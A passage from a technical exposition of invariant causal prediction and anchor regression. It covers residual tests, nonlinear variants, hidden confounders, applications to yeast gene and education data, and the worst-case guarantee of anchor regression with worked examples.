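Method II is faster. It fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals in each environment with those in the rest, using a t-test for the means and an F-test for the variances. It corrects for the number of environments and takes twice the smaller of the two p-values. The test is approximate because it does not account for sampling error in the fitted coefficients. The method extends easily to a binary target, where one can compare the mean residuals of a logistic regression.

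Pooling can hide a difference between environments. In the earlier example where the environments differ only in the sign of Y's effect on X₂, the slope for predicting Y from X₂ is 2/3 in the first environment and −2/3 in the second. With equal sample sizes, the pooled slope is about zero. The residuals are then approximately the values of Y, which have variance 2 in both environments, so Method II accepts {X₂}. Method I applies the slope of 2/3 to the second environment and obtains a statistic of about 9.

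The R package for invariant causal prediction tests residual means and variances by default. According to R Documentation's *Invariant Causal Prediction*, users can add a check for correlation between residuals and predictors within each environment, which would detect the reversed sign. They can also choose rank-based tests that do not require normal errors. A Python version, causalicp, offers only Method II.

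### Tests for nonlinear models

If the true relation is curved, a linear test may reject S* far more often than α allows, and the guarantee is lost. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, construct a case where the linear procedure names an effect as a cause. The environments shift X₁, and

Y = X₁ + ½X₁² + N_Y;  X₂ = Y − X₁ + ½X₁² + N₂,

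with normal noise terms of equal variance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X₂ = X₁² + N_Y + N₂. One can therefore write

Y = X₁ + ½X₂ + ½(N_Y − N₂).

The last term is independent of both predictors, because the difference of two independent normal variables with equal variance is independent of their sum. A linear formula in X₁ and X₂ therefore fits every environment equally well. A linear formula in X₁ alone does not, because the best slope depends on where X₁ lies on the curve. With enough data, {X₁, X₂} is the only set the linear test accepts, so the procedure wrongly reports X₂, an effect of Y, as a cause. This happens only if the functions match exactly. In a milder example by the same researchers, the linear procedure reports an indirect cause instead of the direct ones.

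A nonlinear version has to test whether Y is independent of the environment given X_S, without assuming linearity. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that when X_S is continuous, any test that keeps its level for every possible distribution has no power against any alternative. Its probability of rejecting a false hypothesis is never higher than its level. Part of the difficulty is that two observations almost never have the same value of X_S, so one has to assume something about how Y varies between nearby values.

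Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six tests, each of which requires the relation to be simple in some sense.

| Test | What it checks | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel conditional independence | Whether a general measure of dependence between Y and the environment, given X_S, is zero | Requires a fairly simple dependence on X_S |
| Residual prediction | Whether the environment and X_S help predict the residuals of a nonlinear regression | Requires additive noise of a known shape |
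| Environment prediction | Whether Y helps predict the environment once X_S is known | Requires near-optimal prediction models |
| Target prediction | Whether the environment helps predict Y once X_S is known | Misses changes that affect only the noise variance |
| Residual distribution | Whether residuals from a pooled nonlinear regression have the same distribution everywhere | Requires additive noise of constant variance; can miss relations that cancel in the pooled fit |
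| Conditional quantiles | Whether equally many observations exceed an estimated quantile of Y given X_S in each environment | Can miss noise that depends on both the environment and X_S |

The residual-distribution test is a nonlinear form of Method II. The two prediction tests are still in use; *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes versions for a binary target. The R function dicp, documented on the R-universe page *Model-Based Causal Feature Selection for General Response Types*, extends the procedure to other target types, including survival times.

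In about 27,000 simulated data sets from a graph with six variables, all six tests kept the rate of false discoveries close to or below 5%. The residual-distribution test, using an additive nonlinear regression and separate tests for mean and variance, was the most reliable across settings. But the procedure missed many causes. The average overlap between reported and true causes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most about a third for a target with one parent and about a tenth for a target with three.

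The low error rate does not show that the tests were valid. Heinze-Deml and colleagues note that a test may reject S* more often than α and still cause few false discoveries, because the remaining accepted sets often have no variable in common. For the target with one parent, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 observations reduced the number of correct discoveries. They attribute this to small errors in the fitted curves, which the test can detect in a larger sample and which lead it to reject S*.

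Patel measured how often several tests reject the true set at a nominal level of 5%. A test that grouped observations by their predicted value of Y before comparing environments rejected the true set 49% of the time on linear data. Another test, based on Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure, rejected it in every linear run. That test has to estimate the probability of each environment given X_S, and the interventions were so strong that X_S almost determined the environment. Patel's preferred test, which compared observations with similar values of X_S, had error rates between 6% and 9%.

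Large differences between environments therefore make it easier to reject sets that are not invariant, but they can also invalidate the test of the invariant set. In a simulation with 1,000 candidate variables, 1,000 observations and Patel's preferred test, the intersection of accepted sets contained an average of 0.38 false causes. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the test of S* is valid.

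Heinze-Deml and colleagues recommend the linear version when there is good reason to believe the relation is linear, because they expect it to find more causes. An analyst who tries the nonlinear version only if the linear one rejects every set should halve α in both.

### The cost of testing every subset

There are 2^p subsets of p predictors, which is about a thousand for 10 predictors, a million for 20 and a trillion for 40. Peters and colleagues suggest starting with the empty set and moving on to larger ones. The search can stop if the test accepts the empty set, or once the accepted sets have no variable in common, because Ŝ is then empty. Stopping early leaves the union of intervals incomplete. If there is a cause to report, the search has to test all the subsets.

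An analyst who assumes that Y has at most s causes can ignore larger sets. With 40 predictors and s = 3, this leaves 10,701 subsets to test. The analyst can also select a few promising predictors first, for instance with the lasso (a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero), and test only subsets of these. If the selection contains all the causes with probability at least 1 − α, then Ŝ contains only true causes with probability at least 1 − 2α, because the selection and the test of S* can each fail with probability at most α.

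If variable selection misses a cause, there may be no invariant set, or every invariant set may include false causes. Users may rely on this step without noticing, because the R function by default preselects variables once there are more than 8 predictors according to its code, or 10 according to its help text. Only the option to keep all predictors guarantees coverage without further assumptions. Researchers have since looked for faster algorithms, and *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) proposes one.

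### The 2016 simulations

Peters and colleagues tested the linear procedure on simulated data, where the true causes are known. They drew 100 settings at random and generated 1,000 data sets from each. The models were linear with normal noise and had between 5 and 40 variables, one of which was the target. Each data set had two environments, each with 100 to 500 observations. In the second environment, interventions changed the noise of one or more variables and sometimes also the coefficients. These interventions could affect the target's own equation, which violates the assumption of the theorem.

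The comparison included several methods that reconstruct causal graphs. Greedy equivalence search (GES) looks for the graph that best fits the pooled data, with a penalty for complexity. A variant called GIES also accounts for interventions. LiNGAM infers the direction of arrows from non-Gaussian noise. The comparison also included two methods that keep all variables with a statistically significant relation to the target.

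Invariant causal prediction, using Method I at the 5% level, kept the probability of selecting a false cause at or below 5%. For every other method, this probability reached 40% or more in some settings. The other methods have no guarantee of controlling this error, so the comparison shows how large it can become without one, not that they failed by their own standards.

However, LiNGAM did best at finding exactly the right set of causes in 54 of the 100 settings, followed by invariant causal prediction in 23, GIES with known intervention targets in 14 and GES in 3. A method that reported no causes was counted as correct when the target had none, which favours cautious methods. No single feature of the settings, such as the sample size or the strength of the interventions, explained which method did best.

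LiNGAM found the exact set of causes more often than invariant causal prediction did in many settings, even though it relies on non-normal noise and the noise in each environment was normal. Peters and colleagues explain that pooling two environments with different noise variances gives a mixture that is not normal, which LiNGAM can use to infer causal directions. But an observation from the second environment has altered noise in several variables at once, which violates LiNGAM's assumption that the noise terms are independent, so no theorem justifies using it on the pooled data.

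## What invariant causal prediction assumes and how much it finds

The coverage theorem requires that the target's parents form an invariant set and that the test rarely rejects this set. The parents are invariant only if the environments do not change the target's own equation and the target does not influence which environment a case belongs to. The parents must also all be measured, with no hidden confounder between them and the target.

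If one of these premises is false, the parents are usually not invariant. Peters and colleagues distinguish two cases. Often no other set is invariant either, so a test with enough power rejects every set and the procedure reports no causes, which is uninformative but not wrong. Sometimes another set is invariant, and the procedure then reports the variables common to all such sets, even if they are not parents.

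### Changes to the target's own equation

In the earlier model, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Suppose the second environment adds an amount s to Y and changes nothing else. Every regression then has a different intercept in the second environment, so none of the four candidate sets is invariant, and with large samples the procedure reports nothing.

Smaller samples are more dangerous because some sets are harder for a test to reject than others. The mean residual changes by s residual standard deviations for {X₁}, by 0.71s for the empty set and for {X₁, X₂}, and by only 0.41s for {X₂}. With s = 0.5, 200 observations per environment and α = 5%, Method II accepts {X₂} in about two samples out of three and usually rejects the other sets. The procedure then reports X₂, an effect of Y, as a cause. The coverage theorem holds whatever the power of the tests, but if its premise is false, avoiding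 such errors depends on the tests having enough power to reject the sets.

Peters and colleagues reply that analysts can often rule out such a change. In a gene-deletion experiment, for example, they know which gene each deletion removed. If they don't know whether an environment changed Y, they may still be willing to assume that at most V environments did. The modified procedure tests whether a set of predictors has the same relation to Y within each group of environments that omits at most V of them, and rejects the set only if every group fails. Y's parents pass whenever the test accepts them in the environments that did not change Y, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

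This repair reduces power because it also gives every wrong set more chances to pass. With ten environments and V = 2, there are 56 groups to test for each set. With two environments and V = 1, the method is useless, because any single environment counts as a group and a relation cannot vary within one environment.

### Hidden causes

A hidden cause of Y is harmless if it is independent of Y's measured parents and the environments do not change it or its causes. It then acts as part of the noise in Y.

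A hidden confounder can make the procedure miss a true cause. In the household example, the thermostat setting (X) affects electricity use (Y), but hours at home (H) affect both, and the landlord has no record of H. The households that got the letter about heating form one environment, and the rest form the other. The least-squares slope is 3.5 in both groups, but average use in the letter group is 2.5 units above what the other group's regression line predicts, so {X} is not invariant. The empty set is not invariant either, because the letter lowers average use by 1 unit. With enough data, the procedure rejects both sets and reports no causes.

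For such cases, Peters and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis. It holds for a set S if there are coefficients γ, zero outside S, for which Y − γ·X has the same distribution in every environment. This remainder no longer has to be independent of the predictors. In the household example, the remainder for γ = 1 is 5H + N₃, which the letter does not affect. For any other γ, its mean differs between the groups by γ − 1. The weaker hypothesis therefore identifies the true coefficient, as does using the letter as an instrument.

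It can succeed where two-stage least squares fails. Suppose the letter makes some people turn the thermostat up and others turn it down, adding noise to X without changing its average. The first stage of two-stage least squares then finds no effect of the letter on X. But the added noise raises the variance of Y − γX in the letter group unless γ = 1, so we can still identify the coefficient from the distribution of the remainder. The same argument works for several predictors and a single letter, provided that the noise varies in every direction. The weaker hypothesis also allows Y to affect X, for instance if high consumption prompts tenants to turn the heating down, whereas the standard version excludes feedback loops that include the target.

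The coverage guarantee still holds with a hidden confounder, as long as the environments do not change that confounder. But the computation is harder. Least squares no longer finds the right γ, because the remainder may be correlated with X. In general one has to try a grid of values for γ, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, ask what the parents of Y are when some variables are hidden. If X affects a hidden variable M and M affects Y, then X becomes a parent of Y in the graph of measured variables, so whether X is a "direct cause" depends on which variables are measured. They prove that this enlarged set of parents is invariant if there is no hidden confounding and nobody intervenes on the hidden variables. With a hidden confounder, only the weaker kind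 of invariance holds, and they assume that instruments are available to identify the effects.

For normally distributed targets, Borriero and colleagues test whether the residual variances and covariances are equal across environments. Among the accepted sets, they choose the one that best balances fit and simplicity. In a simulation with eight measured and three hidden variables, where no hidden variable confounded a parent and its target, this method recovered the correct parents of two targets in 92% of 50 runs. The coverage theorem concerns the variables common to all accepted sets, so it does not apply to a set chosen this way.

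### Indirect causes in the answer

Hidden confounding can also make the procedure report an indirect cause. Suppose the landlord knows each thermostat's factory default D, so that X = D + H + N₂, and H is still hidden. The environments are two housing estates, and the defaults vary more in one than in the other. The set {X} is not invariant, because its least-squares slope depends on the variance of X. The set {D} is invariant, since Y = D + 6H + N₂ + N₃ in both estates. The set {D, X} is also invariant, and its best prediction is 3.5X − 2.5D in both. The procedure reports D, which affects electricity use only through the thermostat setting.

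Strictly speaking, this answer is false, because D is not a parent of Y. Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, any variable mistaken for a parent is still an indirect cause of Y, even if there are hidden variables. They start from any invariant set that contains variables with no effect on Y. They remove one of these variables that affects nothing else in the set, and the remaining set is still invariant. Repeating this step leaves an invariant set of only direct and indirect causes, which must contain the variables common to all invariant sets.

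The result assumes faithfulness, meaning that no effects cancel exactly. *Boosting Local Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Expression Data* (2019) points out that the original guarantee does not need this assumption. The result also does not protect against an invalid test. In a nonlinear example from Heinze-Deml and colleagues, a linear test rejected the true parents of Y, and the procedure wrongly identified an effect of Y as a cause.

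### Environments that depend on the target

The procedure can also fail when the target influences the environment label. Suppose the landlord has data from only one town and divides the households into those with high bills and those with low bills. Households with high bills tend to use more than their thermostat setting and hours at home would predict, because a high bill partly results from unexplained high use. The true parents therefore fail the test. But the regression of use on the bill has the same slope and residual variance in both groups, because selecting cases by the value of a predictor does not change a linear relation. Every invariant set includes the bill, so the procedure reports the bill as a cause, and more data makes this error more likely.

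Peters and colleagues therefore allow any split based on a variable that Y does not affect, such as one whose value was set before Y's. A random split is also valid, but it identifies no causes of Y, because Y then has the same distribution in both halves and the empty set is invariant.

### Conditions for finding all the parents

A procedure that always reported no causes would satisfy the coverage theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee that invariant causal prediction finds any. Which causes it can find depends on the environments. With unlimited data, adding an environment can add variables to those it reports but cannot remove any, while merging two environments can remove variables but cannot add any. In small samples, merging may still help because each comparison then uses more observations.

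Peters and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies all the parents in linear models with normal noise and no hidden variables, given data without interventions and one of the following:

- For each predictor, an environment that fixes this predictor alone at a value other than its usual mean.
- For each predictor, an environment that changes the mean or variance of this predictor's noise alone.
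- A single environment that disturbs the noise of all predictors at once, by random factors or shifts that are independent of each other and have continuous distributions.

The third condition suits experiments with poorly controlled side effects, such as gene deletions that also disturb other genes.

The argument for the first condition goes as follows. Suppose some set with the wrong coefficients b were invariant. Its residual is

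Y − b·X = (β − b)·X + N_Y,

where β are the true coefficients. Among the variables for which β and b differ, choose one that affects none of the others, say X_k. In the environment that fixes only X_k at a, the other terms keep their distribution, while the mean of the residual moves by (β_k − b_k)(a − E[X_k]). This is not zero, so the set is not invariant after all. Only sets with the true coefficients remain, and these contain every parent.

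The value a must differ from the usual mean, as a counterexample by Peters and colleagues demonstrates. Let

X₁ = N₁;  X₂ = −X₁ + N₂;  Y = X₁ + X₂ + N_Y,

where N₁ and N₂ have the same distribution with mean zero. The direct effect of X₁ on Y and its effect through X₂ cancel, so Y = N₂ + N_Y. Fixing X₁ at 0 leaves this unchanged. Fixing X₂ at 0 gives Y = N₁ + N_Y, which has the same distribution. The experimenters have intervened on both causes, but the distribution of Y never changes, the empty set is invariant, and the procedure finds nothing. Had they fixed X₂ at 1, the mean of Y would have moved to 1 and the empty set would have failed.

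Intervening on every predictor is demanding, and often much less is enough. A parent of Y is the youngest if it affects no other parent. A second theorem covers graphs in which every other parent has an arrow into the youngest one. In these graphs, a single intervention on the youngest parent identifies all the parents, even if the analyst does not know which variable it is. The theorem holds for generic parameters, meaning that the coefficients and noise variances that violate it have probability zero when drawn from a continuous distribution.

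The household example has this structure now that H is recorded, and the thermostat is the youngest parent. If the second environment shifts only the thermostat settings, neither {X} nor {H} is invariant, and the procedure finds both causes. If it disturbs only the hours at home, {H} alone is invariant, and the procedure misses the thermostat.

*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) gives a general formula for what the procedure returns with unlimited data, assuming that the analyst has measured all variables, that no effects cancel and that the environments do not act directly on Y. Under these assumptions, the procedure finds a parent of Y if and only if the environments act on that parent directly or it is also a parent of some direct or indirect cause of Y on which they act. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation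 in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) that the available environments typically do not identify the invariant set needed for prediction elsewhere.

### Searching for ancestors

In a chain where W affects X₁ and X₁ affects Y, {W} and {X₁} are both invariant if the environments change only W. These sets share no variable, so invariant causal prediction returns the empty set, even with unlimited data. It would have found X₁ if W had not been measured. One remedy is to restrict the search to Y's parents, Y's direct effects, and the other parents of those effects. Mogensen and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, this never makes the answer less informative.

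Their own method, invariant ancestry search, looks for minimal invariant sets, which are invariant sets that stop being invariant if any member is removed, and reports their union. In the chain, this gives W and X₁. With unlimited data, the union contains only ancestors of Y, meaning its direct and indirect causes, even if some variables are hidden. When all variables are measured and the environments do not act on Y directly, the union also includes everything that invariant causal prediction would report.

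Ancestry search returns a larger set than invariant causal prediction, but it needs a stronger assumption about the test. It takes a union, so wrongly accepting a set can add false variables, whereas the same error can only shrink the intersection that invariant causal prediction takes. The guarantee for ancestry search therefore holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the test has the power to reject the relevant sets that are not invariant. Ancestry search also needs a correction for multiple testing. It is safe to divide α by the number of subsets, which is 32,768 for 15 predictors, but Mogensen and colleagues conjecture that dividing by 243 would be enough in that case.

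As an extra safeguard, they test the empty set at a much stricter significance level than other sets. If a test barely rejects the empty set, the environments have a weak effect on Y and the test probably lacks the power to reject other wrong sets. In their simulations with 100 observations, the method generally found no ancestors.

### Yeast genes

Peters and colleagues applied invariant causal prediction to measurements of 6,170 genes in yeast. One environment consisted of 160 observational samples of ordinary yeast, and the other of 1,479 strains that each lacked a single gene. If the method identifies gene A as a cause of gene B, researchers can check the result by seeing whether B responds in the strain without A.

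To keep this check fair, they divided the deleted genes into three groups and looked for effects of the genes in each group using only the strains from the other two. They also left out any strain that lacked the target gene, because deleting it changes the target's own equation. For each target, they used a preliminary regression to select ten candidate causes, then tested sets of up to three. They kept only results with a single cause. To guard against false assumptions, they made no prediction for a target unless at least one set fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1.

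This left eight predictions that could be tested with the deletion strains, and six were right. A prediction counted as right if deleting the supposed cause moved the target's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of random guesses are right by this standard, and the chance of getting more than four right out of eight is less than one in a thousand. Two methods that estimate causal graphs each got two right among their eight strongest predictions, and ranking pairs by correlation got one or two.

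The hit rate depended on analysis choices such as the fit threshold. When this threshold was lowered to 0.01, the analysis included more targets whose data fitted no model well.

| Test and preliminary regression | Fit threshold 0.1 | Fit threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Method II, boosting | 6 of 8 | 9 of 21 |
| Method II, lasso | 5 of 8 | 8 of 17 |
| Method I, boosting | 3 of 4 | 6 of 7 |
| Method I, lasso | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |

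With Method II, the looser threshold added mostly wrong predictions. This fits the view that a poor fit for every set suggests a premise is false. Every version did better than guessing, but the numbers are too small to rank them.

Two errors among eight predictions are more than the theory would lead us to expect, because Peters and colleagues set the level so that the chance of any false cause in the whole study would be about 1%. They suggest that nonlinear relations, hidden variables or unintended effects of the deletions may have caused the errors, or that the 1% criterion used to check the predictions missed some real effects. That criterion also does not distinguish direct from indirect causes, so the six successes do not confirm that the predicted causes are direct.

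The yield was tiny, given that about 800,000 of the roughly nine million pairs of a deleted gene and a possible target would count as effects by the same criterion. Mogensen and colleagues later applied ancestry search to these data, testing one candidate cause at a time, and found 23 pairs, of which 7 were correct. Stricter testing of the empty set raised the share of correct pairs above 80% but left five pairs or fewer.

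### College degrees

The second application in the original paper uses observational data on 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools, with 13 attributes that include test scores, family income and parents' education. The target is whether a pupil went on to earn a bachelor's degree. Peters and colleagues split the pupils into two groups at the median distance from home to the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles. Distance can be used to split the pupils because it precedes the degree.

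The procedure accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 subsets of the 13 attributes. It rejected the empty set because pupils who lived near a college earned degrees at a different rate from those who lived farther away. Only two of the 90% confidence intervals excluded zero. A higher test score raised the probability of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it.

Both findings are plausible, but nobody can check them against an experiment, and Peters and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. The assumptions behind them may not hold. Living near a college may make it cheaper to attend, in which case distance affects the target directly. Motivation, which the data do not record, could raise both test scores and the chance of a degree. 1,565 sets passed the test, but this is weak evidence against such problems because the two groups of pupils may be too similar for the test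 to reject more.

### Devices with known causes

Better evidence requires a real system whose causes are known. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two such systems, a computer-controlled wind tunnel and a computer-controlled light tunnel. In the light tunnel, a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light shines through two rotating polarizers, and sensors measure the brightness at several points. Gamella et al. derived the causal graph from physics and the device's design, and confirmed its arrows with randomized experiments. The absence of an arrow is less certain, because an effect may be too weak to detect.

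Gamella and colleagues tested the idea behind invariant causal prediction on the tunnel, though they did not run the method itself. They used linear regression to predict the first light sensor's reading, then changed the lamp, the sensor settings or a polarizer. The model that used only the causes, the three colour settings, had the most stable error across these environments. Models with additional variables predicted better under the training conditions but worse once an intervention affected those variables.

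Recovering the causes from such data has proved harder. Gamella and colleagues used light-tunnel data to test two methods that reconstruct whole causal graphs, GES and a method that uses interventions with unknown targets. Both found the strong, linear effects of the colour settings on the sensor readings but did poorly on the nonlinear effects of the polarizer angles and the weak effects of several small LEDs.

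*Causal generalized linear models via Pearson risk invariance* (2024) applies a method related to invariant causal prediction to find the causes of the second sensor's reading, searching all 512 subsets of nine preselected variables. The true causes are the red, green and blue settings and two small LEDs. The method found red and green but missed the other three, and it wrongly included the readings of three visible-light sensors. Those sensors respond to the same light, so their readings help to predict the target without affecting it. Gamella and colleagues observed that the LEDs' effect is visible only when the lamp is dim or the polarizers block most of its light, which makes the LEDs hard for any method to find.

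## How anchor regression works and what it guarantees

Invariant causal prediction often identifies few causes or none, and someone who only wants predictions may not need to know the causes. Anchor regression fits one set of coefficients using all the predictors. Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed it for future environments that differ in the same ways as those in the training data, but possibly by larger amounts.

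### Anchors and instruments

An anchor is an observed variable A that causes variation in the training data and that no other variable in the model affects. It can be a number or a label for an environment, such as a hospital, day or laboratory batch. The analyst codes labels as a set of 0–1 variables. The anchor is used to choose the coefficients but is not part of the prediction formula, so the analyst doesn't need its value for new cases.

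Unlike an instrument, an anchor may affect the target or the hidden confounders directly. The landlord's letter about heating is therefore a valid anchor even if it also prompts people to switch off lights. With this looser requirement, the method can no longer be used to infer causal effects, as *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) notes, and its guarantee is about prediction error instead.

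### The loss

Suppose all variables have mean zero. With coefficients b, the residual is R = Y − b·X. A linear regression of R on the anchor splits it into the part that the anchor explains, written P_A R, and the part that is left. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimizes

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ·E[(P_A R)²].

In anchor regression, γ is a non-negative number that the analyst chooses to set how much weight the loss gives to errors that vary with the anchor. The same symbol stood for a vector of coefficients in invariant causal prediction.

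If the anchor is an environment label, P_A R is simply the mean residual in each environment. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes the loss for this case as

Σ w_e·σ_e² + γ·Σ w_e·μ_e²,

where w_e is the share of the data from environment e, and μ_e and σ_e² are the mean and variance of the residual there. A large γ therefore penalizes formulas whose predictions are systematically too high in some environments and too low in others. It puts no extra penalty on an environment where the errors merely scatter more.

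Three values of γ give familiar methods.

- **γ = 0** ignores the errors that the anchor explains. The result is the same as removing the anchor's linear effect from X and Y and then running least squares on what remains. With environment labels, this uses only the differences between cases within the same environment.
- **γ = 1** gives ordinary least squares, because the two parts of the residual are uncorrelated and their mean squares add up to E[R²].
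- **γ → ∞** gives two-stage least squares with the anchor as the instrument, provided that method has a unique solution. If there are fewer anchors than predictors, many coefficient vectors may leave no error for the anchor to explain. The limit is then the one among them with the smallest squared error.

Anchor regression coefficients can be computed by ordinary least squares on transformed data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues transform each variable by keeping the part that the anchor does not explain and multiplying the part that it does explain by √γ. With environment labels as the anchor and γ = 4, for instance, the transformation moves each environment's averages twice as far from the overall average and leaves the differences within environments unchanged. One can think of the result as artificial data from more extreme environments. The usual p-values and confidence intervals from this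 regression are not valid because of possible hidden confounding. If there are more predictors than observations, the analyst can run the lasso on the transformed data instead.

### A worked example

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with one predictor, one hidden confounder H and an anchor that takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability:

X = A + H + N_X;  Y = X + 2H + N_Y.

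H and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The anchor affects Y only through X, so it is also a valid instrument, and the causal coefficient is 1. Substituting the first equation into the residual gives

Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)N_X + N_Y.

The anchor explains the first term, which has mean square (1 − b)². The loss is therefore

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)².

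Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

The transformed data give the same answer. The transformation replaces A with √γ·A, so the variance of X becomes γ + 2 and its covariance with Y becomes γ + 4.

Now suppose that in a new environment X = t + H + N_X, where t is a fixed shift, and the equation for Y is unchanged. The first term of the residual becomes (1 − b)t, and the expected squared error is

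(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + t²(1 − b)².

| γ | Coefficient b | Error under shift t | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 + t² | 3 | 6.24 | 19 |
| 1 (least squares) | 5/3 | 3.22 + 0.44t² | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 9/7 | 4.02 + 0.08t² | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| ∞ (causal coefficient) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without a shift, the causal coefficient has the largest error of the four, because it does not use X as evidence about H. Its error stays at 5 under every shift, while the other three errors grow. Least squares has a smaller error than the causal coefficient until the shift reaches 2 in either direction. The coefficient for γ = 5 has a smaller error than least squares once the shift exceeds about 1.48, and a smaller error than the causal coefficient until the shift reaches about 3.46. In this example, the coefficient for a given γ predicts better than the causal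 coefficient as long as t² is below 2γ + 2.

The error under shift t equals the loss with γ replaced by t². The coefficient for γ = 5 therefore has the lowest error of any coefficient at a shift of √5, or about 2.24, in either direction. Its error is smaller at every smaller shift, so its worst error over all shifts up to √5 is 4.43. No other coefficient has a lower worst error over this range. Least squares has a worst error of 5.44, and the causal coefficient has one of 5.

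### The worst-case theorem

The same reasoning works with many predictors, hidden variables and anchors. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume a linear structural causal model,

(X, Y, H) = B·(X, Y, H) + ε + M·A,

which lists the predictors, the target and the hidden variables in one vector. The matrix B contains the effects of these variables on each other, and ε contains their noise terms, which have mean zero and are independent of the anchors. The model allows feedback loops as long as the equations have a unique solution.

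The shift matrix M has a row for each variable in the list and a column for each anchor. Each entry is the amount that one unit of the anchor adds to that variable's equation. In the worked example, the entries are 1 for X and 0 for Y and H. If the anchor is an instrument, only the rows for the predictors have nonzero entries.

In a new environment, a vector v of shifts takes the place of M·A, while B and the distribution of ε stay the same. The theorem concerns all shifts v that satisfy

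(u·v)² ≤ γ·E[(u·MA)²] for every direction u.

In words, the squared size of the shift in any direction may be at most γ times the average squared size of the training shifts in that direction. Call this set of shifts C_γ. Then, for every b,

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ·E[(P_A R)²] = the largest value of E_v[(Y − b·X)²] over all v in C_γ.

The left side is the anchor regression loss, which the analyst can estimate from the training data without knowing B or M or observing H. The right side is the worst-case risk over C_γ. Since the two are equal for every b, the coefficients that minimize the loss also minimize the worst-case risk among all linear formulas in the predictors.

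The proof has three steps.

1. Solving the linear equations turns the residual into a weighted sum of noise and shifts, w·(ε + v), with weights w that depend on b and B. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so the expected squared error under v is E[(w·ε)²] + (w·v)².
2. In the training data the shift is M·A. The anchor therefore explains w·MA and leaves w·ε, so E[(w·ε)²] is the first part of the loss and E[(w·MA)²] is the mean square in the second.
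3. By the definition of C_γ, with w as the direction u, (w·v)² is at most γ·E[(w·MA)²]. Some shift in C_γ reaches this bound. Londschien gives it explicitly as v = Kw/√(w·Kw), where K = γ·M·E[AAᵀ]·Mᵀ.

The argument also covers random shifts if the average of (u·v)² satisfies the same bound. Londschien points out that the noise must be uncorrelated with the anchors but need not be independent of them, so some environments may be noisier than others. The worst-case risk is then defined for noise averaged over the training environments, so a particularly noisy environment can have a larger error than the theorem's bound even if C_γ contains its shift.

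With γ = 1, the theorem applies to ordinary least squares, so ordinary least squares has the lowest worst-case risk over shifts about as large as those in the training data. With γ = 0, the set C_γ contains only the zero shift. C_γ grows in proportion to √γ in every direction in which the anchors moved the training data, but it never extends to other directions.

### Which shifts the guarantee covers

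The set C_γ depends on where the anchor enters the model. In the household example, the thermostat setting is X = H + N₂ and electricity use is Y = X + 5H + N₃, where H, the number of hours at home, is hidden. The table shows the effect of large γ for four anchors.

| What the anchor changes in the training data | Coefficient as γ → ∞ |
|---|---|
| Thermostat settings, as with a letter about heating | 1 |
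| Hours at home, as with holiday weeks | 6 |
| Thermostat settings, and use by half as much again, as with a letter that also affects lights | 1.5 |
| Electricity use alone, as with a new appliance | 3.5 |

Only the first coefficient is the thermostat's causal effect. The second is the slope that gave stable forecasts under lockdowns. Anchor regression can find this slope without a record of the hours at home, as long as those hours changed in the training data.

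In the third case, suppose that a new letter campaign differs in strength from the training average, so that it lowers the settings by an extra s and use by a further s/2. The prediction bX then has the expected squared error

(6 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + s²(b − 1.5)².

A slope of 1.5 gives an error of 21.5 however strong the campaign is, while the causal slope of 1 gives an error of 26 + s²/4. A slope of 1.5 is therefore a good choice for predicting use under further letters of this kind. It would not be safe if a later campaign affected only the thermostats, because that shift lies in a different direction.

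In the last case, the anchor does not affect X, so no multiple of X can cancel the anchor's effect on use. Anchor regression gives the same slope of 3.5 for every γ, and its error grows without limit as the shift grows. The theorem still holds, but even the lowest worst-case risk is large. If there were several predictors, one that is an effect of Y could help, just as X₂ was the safe predictor under shifts in Y in an earlier example.

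Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the residual has the same distribution under all shifts, however large, in the directions that the anchors cover if and only if it is uncorrelated with every anchor in the training data. This is the same kind of invariance as in the weaker version of invariant causal prediction for data with hidden confounders.

The range of shifts covered also depends on the number of anchors. Suppose a single anchor adds 1 to a predictor X₁ and 2 to a hidden confounder. The theorem then covers only shifts that move the confounder by exactly twice as much as X₁. If a second anchor, uncorrelated with the first, moves X₁ alone, the set of covered shifts becomes an ellipse that includes all combinations of the two shifts up to a certain size. When more directions are covered, the method may give up accuracy to guard against shifts that never occur.

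### When γ makes no difference

If the coefficients for γ = 0 and γ → ∞ agree, they are the same for every γ in between, because coefficients that minimize both parts of the loss also minimize any weighted sum of them. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this agreement anchor stability.

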